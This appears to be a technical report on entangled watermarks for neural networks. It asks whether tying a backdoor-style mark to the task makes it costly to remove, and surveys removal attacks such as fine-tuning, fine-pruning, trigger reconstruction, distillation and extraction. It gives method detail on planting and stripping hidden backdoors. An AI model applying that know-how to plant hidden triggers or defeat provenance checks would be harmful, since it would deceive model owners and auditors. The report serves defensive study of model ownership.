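# Entangled model watermarks: does tying the mark to the task make it costly to remove?

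## Model watermarks and the ways of removing them

A model watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner of a neural network trains into it so they can recognise copies later. It marks the model itself, unlike the watermarks that some AI systems put in the text or images they produce. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, dates the first explicit scheme to 2017. That scheme wrote a string of bits into the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the owner needed access to a suspect model's weights to check it. The watermarks discussed here appear in the model's answers, so an owner can check for them by sending queries.

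Owners watermark their models because a good network is expensive to make and cheap to copy. Making one requires collecting data, often labeling it by hand, paying for the computing and knowing how to tune the training. The result is a file of weights, which a licensed customer can pass on or an insider can steal. A thief may not need the file, because *model extraction* trains a new model on the victim model's answers to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated this against the online services of BigML and Amazon. Its attacks worked on decision trees and simple neural networks, among other models, and later researchers extracted deep networks, which have many layers.

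A watermark is useful only after a model has been stolen, when the owner finds a suspicious model, perhaps running behind a rival's paid service, and wants to show a court or other third party where it came from. By then the thief has usually had time to modify the model.

### A deliberate backdoor

The method adapts an attack called a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a network. A network with a backdoor works normally on ordinary inputs but gives a wrong answer, chosen in advance, on inputs that contain some trigger. Networks can hold backdoors because they usually have more parameters than their task requires. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used this spare capacity to mark a network for its owner. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label and mixed them into the training data of an image classifier. On CIFAR-10,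 a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100 images, against 7% for an unmarked network. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, at 93.8% with the mark when they trained from scratch and 93.4% without it.

A second example, from *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020), is closer to the designs at issue here. Suppose the model reads handwritten digits. The owner takes some images of a "1", paints a small white square on each, labels them "9", and trains the model on them along with the normal digits. The trained model reads plain 1s and 9s correctly but reads a 1 with the square as a 9. The altered images are the *watermark samples*, "1" is their *source class* and "9" their *target class*. An independently trained model would most likely ignore the square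 and answer "1". That difference is the owner's only evidence of copying, so the owner has to choose the trigger carefully. Jia and colleagues point out that a horizontal stroke near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7, so an owner who used that stroke with "7" as the target class would end up accusing honest models.

### What the thief can do

The thief knows or suspects that the model has a watermark but has not seen the watermark samples. A *removal attack* is any procedure meant to disturb the model's rare behaviour on those samples without disturbing its usual behaviour.

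The most obvious removal method is fine-tuning, which means training the stolen network a bit further on ordinary data. Adi and colleagues set out four versions that later papers still use. The thief can update all the layers or only the last one, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and can either start from the existing last layer or first reset it to random values. The choice depends partly on which labels are available. If the thief has no true labels and uses the model's own predictions instead, a network whose last layer hasn't been reset already agrees with them, so there is no error to learn from and nothing changes. Resetting the last layer creates that error. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a large comparison of watermarks and attacks, therefore used true labels for plain fine-tuning and the model's own labels for the versions with a reset.

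Pruning deletes parts of the network. One form sets the smallest weights to zero, as in the tests of *ComMark* (2025), a recent watermarking scheme. Another removes whole neurons. Engineers were already pruning networks to reduce the computation they need when security researchers adopted the method as a defence against malicious backdoors. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean inputs through a backdoored network, recorded each neuron's average activity, and deleted the least active neurons first. They saw roughly three phases. Deleting the first neurons affected neither the task nor the backdoor. The next neurons served only the backdoor, so deleting them weakened it while accuracy held. After that, accuracy began to fall and the pruning stopped. When they allowed accuracy to drop by about 4%, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from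 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% in traffic-sign recognition. Fine-pruning then fine-tunes the pruned network, which recovers some of the lost accuracy and may overwrite what remains of the backdoor.

A more targeted approach is to reconstruct the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues searched, for each label, for the smallest change that would push every input into that label. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so its target label should need an unusually small change, and that change approximates the trigger. The thief can then paste the reconstructed trigger onto ordinary images, label them correctly, and retrain the model on them to remove the backdoor. The search assumes a small trigger that works on inputs from any class, which doesn't quite hold when the owner marks only images of a "1".

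The remaining methods train a new network to imitate the stolen one instead of modifying it. In distillation, the new network learns from the old one's softened outputs. If the old network gives class *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the new one trains on probabilities proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). A higher temperature *T* spreads the probability more evenly and so shows which wrong classes the old network scored relatively high. Model extraction is similar but uses only what the query interface returns, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the top label. Both methods are a problem for the owner because a thief who sends only ordinary digits never sends a 1 with a white square, so none of the answers is directly about the mark.

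Access and data differ a good deal between these methods. The table mostly follows the classification by Lukas and colleagues.

| Method | Access to the victim | Data the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer or all layers | Weights | Task data with true labels |
| Fine-tuning after resetting the last layer | Weights | Unlabelled task data |
| Pruning and fine-pruning | Weights | Clean task data, to find quiet neurons and check accuracy |
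| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Some correctly labelled task data |
| Distillation | Weights | Unlabelled task data |
| Model extraction | Queries only | Unlabelled task data, data from another source, or synthetic inputs |

Experimenters have to judge how much data to allow the thief, and their choice affects the results. Boenisch notes that someone with plenty of labelled data could train their own model and would have little reason to steal one. Experimenters therefore limit the thief's labelled data. *CHIP* (2025), another watermarking scheme, gives the attacker 30% of the original training data, and Lukas and colleagues allow labels on at most a third. Extraction needs more data, but the data need not be labelled. In the experiments of Lukas and colleagues, a thief starting from an untrained network needed about 20,000 images to make a good copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose training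 set had 50,000. A thief starting from a network already trained on something else needed about 5,000. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, both needed at least 500,000.

Besides removal, Boenisch lists suppressing the mark (spotting the owner's queries and answering them differently), forging a claim to it, and writing a second mark over the first. These can let a thief defeat the owner in court while the original mark is still in the network.

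### The ownership test

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the watermark samples and measures how often it gives the chosen label. This share is the *watermark success rate*. A model that never had the mark will also give that label sometimes, by luck or because a sample resembles the target class, so the owner must compare the suspect's rate with the rate for such models, called the *clean-model rate*.

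The gap between a stolen model's success rate and a clean model's can be small and still support a claim of ownership. Jia and colleagues used an ordinary statistical test and assumed that a clean model would give the owner's label at the chance rate, which is 10% for ten classes. If a suspect's success rate is above 23%, about 30 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. At 18.7%, the owner needs just under 100. The number rises sharply as the suspect's rate approaches the clean model's. A thief who removes three quarters of a mark may therefore gain nothing, because the owner can still identify a copy that responds to one sample in four.

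Many papers replace the statistical test with a fixed threshold, but the threshold varies. Lukas and colleagues set one for each scheme by testing 100 randomly generated sets of watermark samples on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and choosing the level that an unmarked model would exceed about 5% of the time. Their threshold for the mark of Jia and colleagues was 5.2%. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later design that also ties the mark to the task, uses 20%. A copy with a success rate of 15% would count as stolen under the lower threshold and as clean under the higher one. Reported success rates may also have the clean-model rate already subtracted, as most of those from Jia and colleagues do.

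The owner must also convince a judge that they didn't invent the samples after seeing the suspect model. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment in advance, which proves that the samples existed by then without revealing them. The owner opens it only in a dispute. Anyone who sees the samples can use them to train the mark out of the model, so the judge has to be trustworthy.

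### Removal cost, and three claims

Any thief can destroy any watermark. Setting every weight to zero will do it, but then there is no model left to use. The interesting quantity is the price, and *removal cost* here means the task accuracy the thief has lost by the time the owner can no longer detect the mark. Write *M* for the marked model, *A*(*M*) for the copy that an attack *A* produces, and θ for the detection threshold. A thief free to choose among attacks will pay

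min over *A* of [accuracy(*M*) − accuracy(*A*(*M*))], subject to success rate(*A*(*M*)) < θ.

Lukas and colleagues call the difference in brackets the stealing loss. They count an attack as successful if it brings the watermark below the threshold with a stealing loss of at most five percentage points.

Some of that loss comes from copying the model through queries, not from the watermark. When Jia and colleagues extracted a CIFAR-10 model carrying their entangled mark, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.8%. With an ordinary mark, it fell from 85.8% to 81.6%. Because the drop is about four points in both cases, it is not evidence that entanglement makes a stolen model less accurate. Testing that would require comparing the accuracy lost in removing an entangled mark with the accuracy lost in removing an ordinary one by the same method.

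Papers in this field often run together three claims that need different evidence.

- The mark survives extraction: a new network trained on the victim's answers still responds to the watermark samples.
- The mark survives fine-tuning: it is still detectable after the thief has trained the stolen weights further, under some stated recipe.
- Every successful removal costs accuracy: whatever the thief does, a copy without the mark is a noticeably worse copy.

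A watermark can survive fine-tuning but be lost when the model is extracted. Adi and colleagues found that marks trained in from the start survived all four kinds of fine-tuning nearly intact. When Jia and colleagues trained a mark into a digit classifier in the same simple way, the mark's success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.3% after extraction. *T2S* (2026), which presents a scheme designed to withstand extraction, reports separate experiments on whether the mark reaches the extracted copy and whether it then resists removal.

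Jia and colleagues state outright that an adversary who tries to remove an entangled mark is forced to sacrifice performance. This is by far the strongest claim, and it is the one under test here. If a mark survives a list of attacks, that supports the claim only to the extent that the list is broad and the attacks are good. A single attack that removes the mark with little loss of performance refutes it, at least for the design in question.

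Adi and colleagues formally define a version of the claim. They call a backdoor persistent if any procedure that removes it and leaves an accurate model could have produced an equally accurate model in the same time from *any* starting network, which means that stealing the marked model gave the thief no head start. The definition has to set aside two trivial cases, those of a thief who hands in a useless model and a thief with the resources to train a new one from scratch. They prove that a watermark built on a persistent backdoor cannot be removed by anyone with much less computing time than training requires. But the theorem assumes persistence, and whether a backdoor in an actual network is persistent has to be tested by experiment. Their experiments on this used fine-tuning.

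### Looking like task data and being represented like it

Entangled watermarks are meant to be similar to the task, and "similar" has two meanings. Watermark samples may look like task data, in the sense that the owner chose them from ordinary inputs or built them from such inputs. This report calls such samples *in-distribution*. Or the network may *represent* them like task data, meaning that watermark samples and ordinary inputs produce overlapping patterns of neuron activity in the network's layers. *Entanglement* refers to this overlap.

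A watermark's resemblance to the task data does not by itself determine whether a network represents the two similarly. Jia and colleagues trained a small network in the usual way on samples such as a "1" with a white square, which differs from an ordinary digit by only a few pixels, yet the network used largely different neurons for marked and unmarked digits. They also tried marks from a foreign dataset, such as handwritten digits for a network that classifies clothing, and added a training term that pulls the internal representations of the marks and the task data together. They used foreign marks for one deeper type of network because entangling these reduced its accuracy less, though they found them hard to entangle.

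The literature uses the labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. Yang and colleagues classify the scheme of Jia and colleagues as out-of-distribution because the white square is a pattern from outside the task. Jia and colleagues call the same kind of sample in-distribution because the digit underneath comes from the training data, and this report follows their usage. Yang and colleagues build their own samples by shrinking four training images from four classes and tiling them into one picture. All the content comes from the task, but hardly any user would submit such a picture, so even an input's resemblance to ordinary task data is a matter of degree.

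Research on malicious backdoors provided an early test of overlap inside the network, and the result should temper expectations for entangled watermarks. After showing that pruning worked against backdoors, Liu and colleagues built one that used the same neurons as the clean task. Pruning could no longer isolate it, but fine-pruning, which retrains the network after deleting neurons, still disabled it. This was a weaker form of entanglement than in later watermark designs, which train the two sets of representations to match.

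## Why a mark that shares features with the task should be costly to remove

Ordinary marks get lost because a network with spare capacity can learn the watermark samples separately from the task, in parts that contribute little to it. A thief who keeps only what the task needs then loses the mark without trying to. Entanglement is meant to make the network use the same features for both, so that damaging the mark also damages performance on the task.

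### Marks learned apart from the task

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, found that distillation removed most of a watermark that had survived other attacks. They generated 1,000 images by random walk (a trail of random pixels starting at the centre of a blank picture), gave them random labels, and trained a network on them together with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network still gave the owner's label for practically every watermark sample after fine-tuning, after pruning at a rate of 40%, and after rounding off the weights. They then distilled it into a smaller network, using a fifth of the training data that they had held back. After allowing for lucky guesses, less than 4% of the mark was left, and the copy still read 98% of ordinary digits correctly.

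Yang, Dang and Chang base their explanation partly on the order in which a network learns. On CIFAR-10, the network learned the general patterns in the photographs first and memorised the random images later. They inferred that the memorised part was largely independent of the part used for classification, so a student trained on answers to ordinary images would never learn it.

Jia and colleagues' finding that marked and unmarked digits activate separate neurons supports the same conclusion. They recorded how often each of the 32 hidden neurons in their small network fired. The marked digits also activated fewer neurons, probably because spotting a square is easier than reading a digit. They found the same pattern in a larger convolutional network. With their entangling term (the soft nearest neighbour loss), the two firing patterns became much more alike.

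These maps support the diagnosis, but they can't show that separate neurons cause extraction to lose the mark. An example by the same researchers suggests a different cause.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The inputs in this example are two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner also wants a secret behaviour: the network should answer 1 whenever *x*₂ = −1, a value that no ordinary input takes. Jia and colleagues wrote down a network that does both:

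σ(R(*x*₁) + 2R(*x*₂) − R(*x*₂ + 2) + 1)

Here R is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output counts as the answer 1 when it is above one half, which happens exactly when the input is positive.

On ordinary inputs, the ReLUs receive no negative values and so have no effect. The expression inside σ is then *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − (*x*₂ + 2) + 1, which simplifies to the task, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. At *x*₂ = −1, the term 2R(*x*₂) is 0 and R(*x*₂ + 2) is 1, which leaves *x*₁. Since *x*₁ is positive, the network outputs 1, as the mark requires.

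A thief now queries the network with ordinary inputs and trains a copy of the same shape on its outputs. The copy that Jia and colleagues report is σ(0.96R(*x*₁) + 0.54R(*x*₂) + 0.54R(*x*₂) − 1), which on ordinary inputs equals σ(0.96*x*₁ + 1.08*x*₂ − 1). It does the task almost perfectly. But at *x*₂ = −1 both ReLU terms in *x*₂ are zero, leaving 0.96*x*₁ − 1, which is never more than −0.04. The copy therefore always outputs 0 there and does not carry the mark.

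The neuron that carries the mark, R(*x*₂ + 2), is active on every ordinary input, so the mark disappeared even though it shared a neuron with the task. Ordinary inputs don't determine what the network does at *x*₂ = −1, because many different settings of the weights give the same outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 but different outputs outside that range. A thief who holds the weights could even remove this mark without changing the output on any ordinary input, by switching to the network σ(R(*x*₁) + R(*x*₂) − 1), which fits the same architecture and has no mark.

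The mark reaches a copy only if learning the ordinary answers also produces the secret behaviour, so it is not enough for the mark and the task to share neurons.

### Putting the mark into ordinary answers

Yang, Dang and Chang tried to bring this about with a method they call "ingrain". The owner first trains a second network, the ingrainer, on nothing but the watermark samples until it has memorised them. The owner then runs ordinary training images through it. Its outputs on those images are useless as classifications, but they carry traces of what it memorised. Finally, the owner trains the real classifier *F* to match both the true label *y* of each ordinary image and the output of the ingrainer *G*:

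loss = *L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) + λ *L*(*F*ₜ(*x*), *G*(*x*))

*L* measures disagreement, *F*ₜ is the classifier's output softened by a high temperature, and λ controls how strongly the owner embeds the mark. The owner also mixes the watermark samples into the training data, as in the older schemes.

On MNIST, about 30% of the mark survived distillation, and the copies were about two percentage points less accurate than copies of an unmarked network. These rates are corrected for chance, so 30% means the copy gives the owner's label for about 37% of the watermark samples, where guessing would give 10%. That is enough for an owner to prove theft. Less of the mark survived on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 watermark samples and the deepest setting, λ = 8, about 15% survived at a distillation temperature of 10. With 10,000 samples, less than 2% survived at any setting.

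The accuracy figures fit less well with the idea that removal is costly. At λ = 8 the marked CIFAR-10 network was only 71% accurate, against 84% for an unmarked one. Distilling it weakened the mark and raised accuracy to 74%. Fine-tuning similarly raised accuracy from 71% to 75% and cut the mark from 100% to 83%, whereas the ordinary mark survived the same treatment intact. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left 82% of the deeply ingrained mark, or 65% when the owner had used 10,000 samples. An owner could still detect these marks easily, but retraining removed more of the mark when the owner had tied it more deeply to the task, contrary to the theory. Yang, Dang and Chang attribute this to the thief retraining without the ingrain term, which leaves nothing to hold the mark in place.

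Ingrain ties the mark to the network's outputs on ordinary data, and nobody measured the overlap inside the network, so this is only indirect evidence about entanglement. Still, it suggests that a mark can become both easier to copy and easier to overwrite.

### A measure of entanglement and two theorems

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, tried to state the theory exactly. Their measure of entanglement compares, in each layer of the network, the average representation of the watermark samples, *h*ʷ, with the average representation of the task data, *h*ᵗ. It takes the cosine of the angle between the two, ignoring its sign, and keeps the lowest value found in any layer:

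entanglement = min over layers of |*h*ʷ · *h*ᵗ| / (‖*h*ʷ‖ ‖*h*ᵗ‖)

A value of 1 means that the two averages point the same way in every layer, and 0 means that they are perpendicular in at least one. Xiao and colleagues chose the minimum because they regard the least similar layer as a bottleneck. (The formal definition allows other summaries of a layer, but their experiments used averages.)

Their first theorem concerns extraction when the victim is a linear model, one that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The thief's copy can only produce weighted sums of the victim's outputs it has seen. If the victim's outputs on the watermark samples are perpendicular to all of those, no weighted sum can reproduce them, so the copy does not inherit the mark.

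That is correct for a linear model, but the condition is about outputs, while entanglement is about internal representations. The condition also rarely holds for the marks in question. A "1" with a white square gets the answer "9", and so does every ordinary 9 the thief submits, so the outputs are far from perpendicular. Yet when a model learns this kind of mark through ordinary training, the mark is still lost in extraction. The theorem also gives a condition under which a mark fails to transfer, whereas the owner needs one under which it transfers.

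The experimental support is better. Xiao and colleagues measured entanglement for several watermarks and malicious backdoors, extracted copies of the models, and found that marks with higher entanglement had higher success rates in the copies. For backdoor-type marks, the rate dropped sharply once entanglement fell below 0.3. The kind of trigger mattered much less, and even a plain sticker carried over well when its entanglement was high. One exception was a variant of the new mark they propose, which relies on a whole artificial class instead of a trigger. It had an entanglement of only 0.04 but still reached a success rate of 69% in the copies, so a nearly perpendicular layer is evidently not always a bottleneck.

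The second theorem is meant to extend the argument from extraction to removal, and it needs a tool called the neural tangent kernel. Take a network with a single output *f*(*x*). For each input there is a gradient φ(*x*), a list of how much the output would change if someone nudged each weight slightly. The kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their lists, *K*(*x*, *x*′) = φ(*x*) · φ(*x*′). It measures how far training on one input spills over to the other. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, one training step on an input *x* with label *y* changes the output on *x*′ by roughly

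−η *K*(*x*′, *x*) (*f*(*x*) − *y*)

If the kernel between *x* and *x*′ is zero, training on *x* does not change the model's output on *x*′. The theory treats the gradients as fixed during training, which is a good approximation for very wide networks and a rough one for narrower networks.

The kernel values for every pairing of a watermark sample with a task input form a matrix. According to the theorem, the norm of this matrix, a measure of its overall size, is at least *N*ʷ × *N* × entanglement, where *N*ʷ and *N* are the numbers of watermark samples and task inputs. If so, entangled representations would guarantee a lot of spillover between the mark and the task.

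The proof has gaps. It assumes a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) with one output, while the experiments use larger architectures with many classes. It treats the norm of a sum as the sum of the norms, although terms of opposite sign can cancel. Its last step also drops the lengths of the average representations, which are in the denominator of the cosine. The inequality fails in a simple case. Suppose that 10 watermark samples and 1,000 task inputs are all the same vector of length 1, and the model is a single linear unit. Entanglement is 1, so the norm should be at least 10,000, but it is √(10 × 1,000) = 100. A version with different scaling might hold for realistic networks, but someone would still have to show that a lot of spillover makes a mark hard to remove.

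### Overlap can make forgetting worse

Xiao and colleagues take the kernel from work on *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier skill when it trains on a later one. That work gives the owner of an entangled mark little reason to expect the mark to survive later training.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, defined forgetting as the sum of squared changes in a network's outputs on the earlier task. With one later task, their bound is

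forgetting ≤ *s*² cos²*θ* ‖*Mr*‖²

The number *s* measures how strongly the earlier task's gradients vary in their main direction. The angle *θ* is the smallest angle between the two tasks' gradient spaces. The residual *r* is the gap between the later task's labels and the network's current outputs, and the matrix *M* weights this gap.

Here the mark is the earlier task and the thief's fine-tuning is the later one. If their gradients are perpendicular, cos *θ* is zero and fine-tuning can't affect the mark. The more the gradients overlap, the more of the mark fine-tuning could erase, but this is an upper limit, so overlap doesn't guarantee forgetting. The residual matters just as much. If the thief fine-tunes on data that the model already fits, the residual is near zero and little changes however large the overlap, so an entangled mark can survive for that reason alone.

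The other source is *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues cite for the link between the size of the kernel matrix and resistance to removal. Its theory and experiments support opposite conclusions.

The theory treats a backdoor as a task that the network learns before the main one, although the owner or attacker normally trains on both together. Yang, Dang and Chang saw the reverse order, but a trigger with a single target label is easier to learn than random images with random labels, which have to be memorised one at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that networks learned several common triggers within ten passes through the data. They then proved that the backdoor remains exactly as it was if its gradients are perpendicular to the weight changes of the later training. A second result bounds the damage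 when the gradients aren't perpendicular, and that bound grows with the overlap between the backdoor's gradients and those of the clean task. In one test consistent with this, they trained a network on a small patch trigger for ten passes, then on clean data alone for a hundred, and the trigger still worked every time.

In their main experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues tested defences on 14 backdoors and concluded that those with *low* orthogonality, meaning more overlap with the task, were the hardest to remove. They measured orthogonality as the angle between the average gradients for backdoored and clean samples. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, where every backdoor started with a success rate above 94%. The last column shows results for neural attention distillation, which retrains the network to match the internal attention patterns of a cleaner teacher network.

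| Backdoor trigger | Angle | Success after fine-pruning | Success after attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 79° | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Invisible noise (Lira) | 73° | 60.4% | 100.0% |
| Striped overlay (SIG) | 72° | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Photo filter (Instagram) | 62° | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Blended reflection | 61° | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Combination of ordinary objects (composite) | 43° | 91.3% | 93.9% |

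The conclusion fits the two ends of the table but not the middle. Two triggers at more than 70° largely survived, while the photo filter, at 62°, was nearly all removed. In a more controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the same patch and changed only how it worked, so that it affected images of just one class, which is also how Jia and colleagues build their marks. The angle fell from about 79° to about 50°. Half of the backdoor then survived fine-pruning for one pair of classes, but less than a tenth did for the other two pairs.

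The theory and the experiments are compatible if they describe different threats. Plain retraining overwrites whatever shares gradients with the new data, so a mark that is separate from the task is protected from it. Pruning and similar defences have to find the backdoor first, which is easier when it is separate. Entanglement therefore makes a mark harder to find but more vulnerable to retraining. The surviving backdoors also don't show that removing them would damage the network's accuracy. Fine-pruning failed to remove the composite backdoor, but accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 91.8%.

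### Are similar tasks forgotten more?

Research on continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks, has studied this question directly, with widely varying answers. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) built a range of second tasks by mixing data from the first task with data from a dissimilar one. Networks forgot most when the similarity between the two tasks was intermediate. Encouraging a network to represent the second task differently from the first reduced forgetting, whereas an entangled mark relies on sharing features with the task.

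*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separates two kinds of similarity between tasks: whether they use the same features, and whether they turn those features into answers in the same way (the "readout"). When one kind was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. Perpendicular features with identical readouts best limited the worst of the forgetting. Complete overlap of both was best in the long run, since the second task is then the same as the first.

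Other work finds that similarity reduces forgetting. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as the later task shared fewer classes with the first. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) partly reconciles the conflicting findings, using an exact formula for linear regression on two tasks. In models with far more parameters than they need, intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting. In models with barely enough parameters to fit the data, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose. The number of tasks can also matter. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) gives a two-task case where greater similarity reduces forgetting, and a four-task case where making two of the tasks less similar reduces it.

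The result for large models is more relevant here, because watermarked networks usually have many spare parameters, which let them hold a mark. An entangled mark also looks like a case of intermediate similarity, because it shares features with the task but its label contradicts its source class. This counts somewhat against the owner. The comparison is loose, though, because the network learns something new from the second task in these studies but very little when a thief fine-tunes it on ordinary data.

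### Similar representations can still be separated

Even if entanglement protected a mark from every routine kind of retraining, removing the mark would not necessarily reduce accuracy. It would do so only if no change to the weights could make the model distinguish the marked samples from the data they resemble while preserving its accuracy.

A two-feature example shows how much harder a mark is to remove when marked images resemble ordinary ones. Suppose a network's last layer scores an image as a "9" by a weighted sum of two features. Ordinary 9s have the features (1, 0), marked 1s have (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), and the current weights are (1, 0). The marked 1s then score cos *θ*, which is close to 1 if the mark is well entangled. To bring their score down to 0 without affecting the 9s, the thief must change the second weight from 0 to −cos *θ*/sin *θ*. The size of that change is about 0.3 when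 the cosine is 0.3 and about 4.9 when it is 0.98. There is no solution only when the cosine is exactly 1.

Entanglement therefore makes the change needed to remove the mark larger, and ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to make that change by chance. But the change hurts the task only if ordinary 9s also vary in the second feature. At a cosine of 0.98, a 9 with a value of 0.1 for that feature would lose about half its score. If no ordinary digit has the feature, as with a white square in the corner, the thief loses nothing. The measure of Xiao and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because it compares averages without accounting for how individual inputs spread around them.

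Training could make the two sets of representations identical in some layer. Changing only the later layers would then not separate them, but the thief can also change the earlier layers, where the square is still visible. Jia and colleagues describe their own design in a similar way, with early layers that learn features common to both kinds of data and later layers that have to tell them apart. The deeper networks that resisted entangling were residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. The researchers think these connections carry forward the differences that training is meant to hide, since comparable convolutional networks without them could entangle the mark.

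A more general objection is that weights with high accuracy and no mark always exist, because an honestly trained model ignores the square and reads digits at least about as well as the marked one. Entanglement can at most make removal harder for a thief with limited resources, the case that Adi and colleagues had in mind when they defined persistence. None of the theorems above deals with how much effort the thief needs.

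The formula for a single training step suggests how a limited thief might try to remove the mark. Let *f* be the score for "9". Training on an ordinary 9 whose score is slightly low raises the score of everything the network represents like a 9, including the marked 1s. Fine-tuning on real 9s therefore reinforces the mark, which is probably the best reason to expect entanglement with the target class to help. Training on ordinary 1s lowers the score of anything that resembles a 1. But both effects are small, because the model already fits both kinds of digit and the residuals are small.

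Suppose instead that the thief has some 1s that the model misclassifies as 9s, because a smudge or some noise gives them nearly the same representation as the watermark samples. When the thief trains on these with the true label "1", the residual and the kernel value are both large, so each step pulls the marked 1s back towards "1". The thief can include ordinary 9s in the same training to keep their scores up. Entanglement with the misclassified 1s therefore speeds up the removal. The thief can't easily collect such images without knowing the trigger, but Xiao and colleagues built an attack that makes rough substitutes by heavily perturbing ordinary images.

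## Experiments that entangle the mark inside the network

Entangled Watermark Embedding, which Jia and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2021, measures how much the network's representations of watermarked and ordinary inputs overlap in each layer and trains the network to increase that overlap. An owner who only adds watermark samples to the training data has no control over how the network represents them.

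The scheme is mainly a defence against model extraction, so most of the evidence is about whether the mark carries over to a copy trained on the victim model's outputs. Jia and colleagues also tried several removal attacks, which are more direct tests of whether a thief has to give up accuracy to remove the mark.

### Measuring the overlap

The scheme measures overlap with the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL). In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) took this loss from earlier work by Salakhutdinov and Hinton and added a temperature to it.

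Take a batch of *b* points divided into two groups, such as marked and ordinary inputs. Each point *x*ᵢ is a list of numbers, usually the activity of one layer of the network. For each point, imagine drawing one of the others at random as its neighbour, with closer points more likely to come up. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the neighbour belongs to the point's own group, averaged over the batch:

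SNNL = −(1/*b*) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²/*T*) / Σₖ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖²/*T*) ]

The sum over *j* covers the other points in the same group as *i*, and the sum over *k* covers every other point in the batch. *T* is the temperature. If *S* is the sum over *j* and *D* is the corresponding sum over the opposite group, each point contributes log(1 + *D*/*S*). The loss is therefore near zero when the groups lie apart and high when points tend to have their nearest neighbours in the other group.

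Suppose a layer has a single neuron, so each representation is one number, and the temperature is 1. The watermark samples are at 0 and 1, and the task data are at 5 and 6. The watermark sample at 1 is a distance of 1 from the other watermark sample, so *S* = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Its nearest task point is at a distance of 4, so *D* is about e⁻¹⁶, or roughly one ten-millionth. The other points are at least as well separated, so the average loss is practically 0.

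The watermark samples are now at 0 and 2, and the task data at 1 and 3. The sample at 0 is 2 away from its partner, so *S* = e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. It is 1 and 3 away from the task points, so *D* = e⁻¹ + e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.368. The sample at 0 therefore contributes log(1 + 20.1) ≈ 3.05. The sample at 2 has a task point on each side, at a distance of 1, and contributes about 3.72. By symmetry, the two task points contribute the same two values, so the average is about 3.4.

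The loss depends heavily on the scale of the representations. If the network multiplied all four by ten, the loss at temperature 1 would jump from 3.4 to about 300, although the points would keep the same order and proportions. Raising the temperature to 100 would bring it back to 3.4. With a fixed temperature, training could increase the loss just by making the representations larger.

To avoid choosing a temperature by hand, Frosst and colleagues define entanglement as the lowest loss at any temperature, and approximate it by adjusting *T* with gradient descent each time they compute the loss. Taking the minimum also removes the effect of scale. In the second example, the loss falls towards log 3 ≈ 1.1 as the temperature rises, because at a very high temperature all three other points are equally likely neighbours and only one is from the same group. For a large batch split evenly between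 two groups, this measure is at most about log 2 ≈ 0.69, which it reaches when no temperature does better than drawing neighbours at random.

SNNL compares individual points, so it captures more than the cosine measure of Xiao and colleagues, which uses only the average of each group. But SNNL measures relative distance, so training can raise *D*/*S* by moving watermark samples towards the task data or by moving them away from one another. Frosst and colleagues found that maximising the loss does spread points out. A high value means that the two groups are intermingled, but they may not coincide, and later layers may still be able to separate them.

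Earlier work gave some reason to expect that an owner could entangle representations with little loss of accuracy. Frosst and colleagues had used the loss on the ordinary classes of a task, training networks to mix the classes in the hidden layers while still separating them in the final answer. Accuracy rose slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it averaged 91.1% with entanglement and 90.3% without. Their explanation was that mixing encourages the hidden layers to find features that several classes share. They had also seen entanglement rise during normal training on CIFAR-10, in every layer of the network's last block except its output layer.

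### Building the mark

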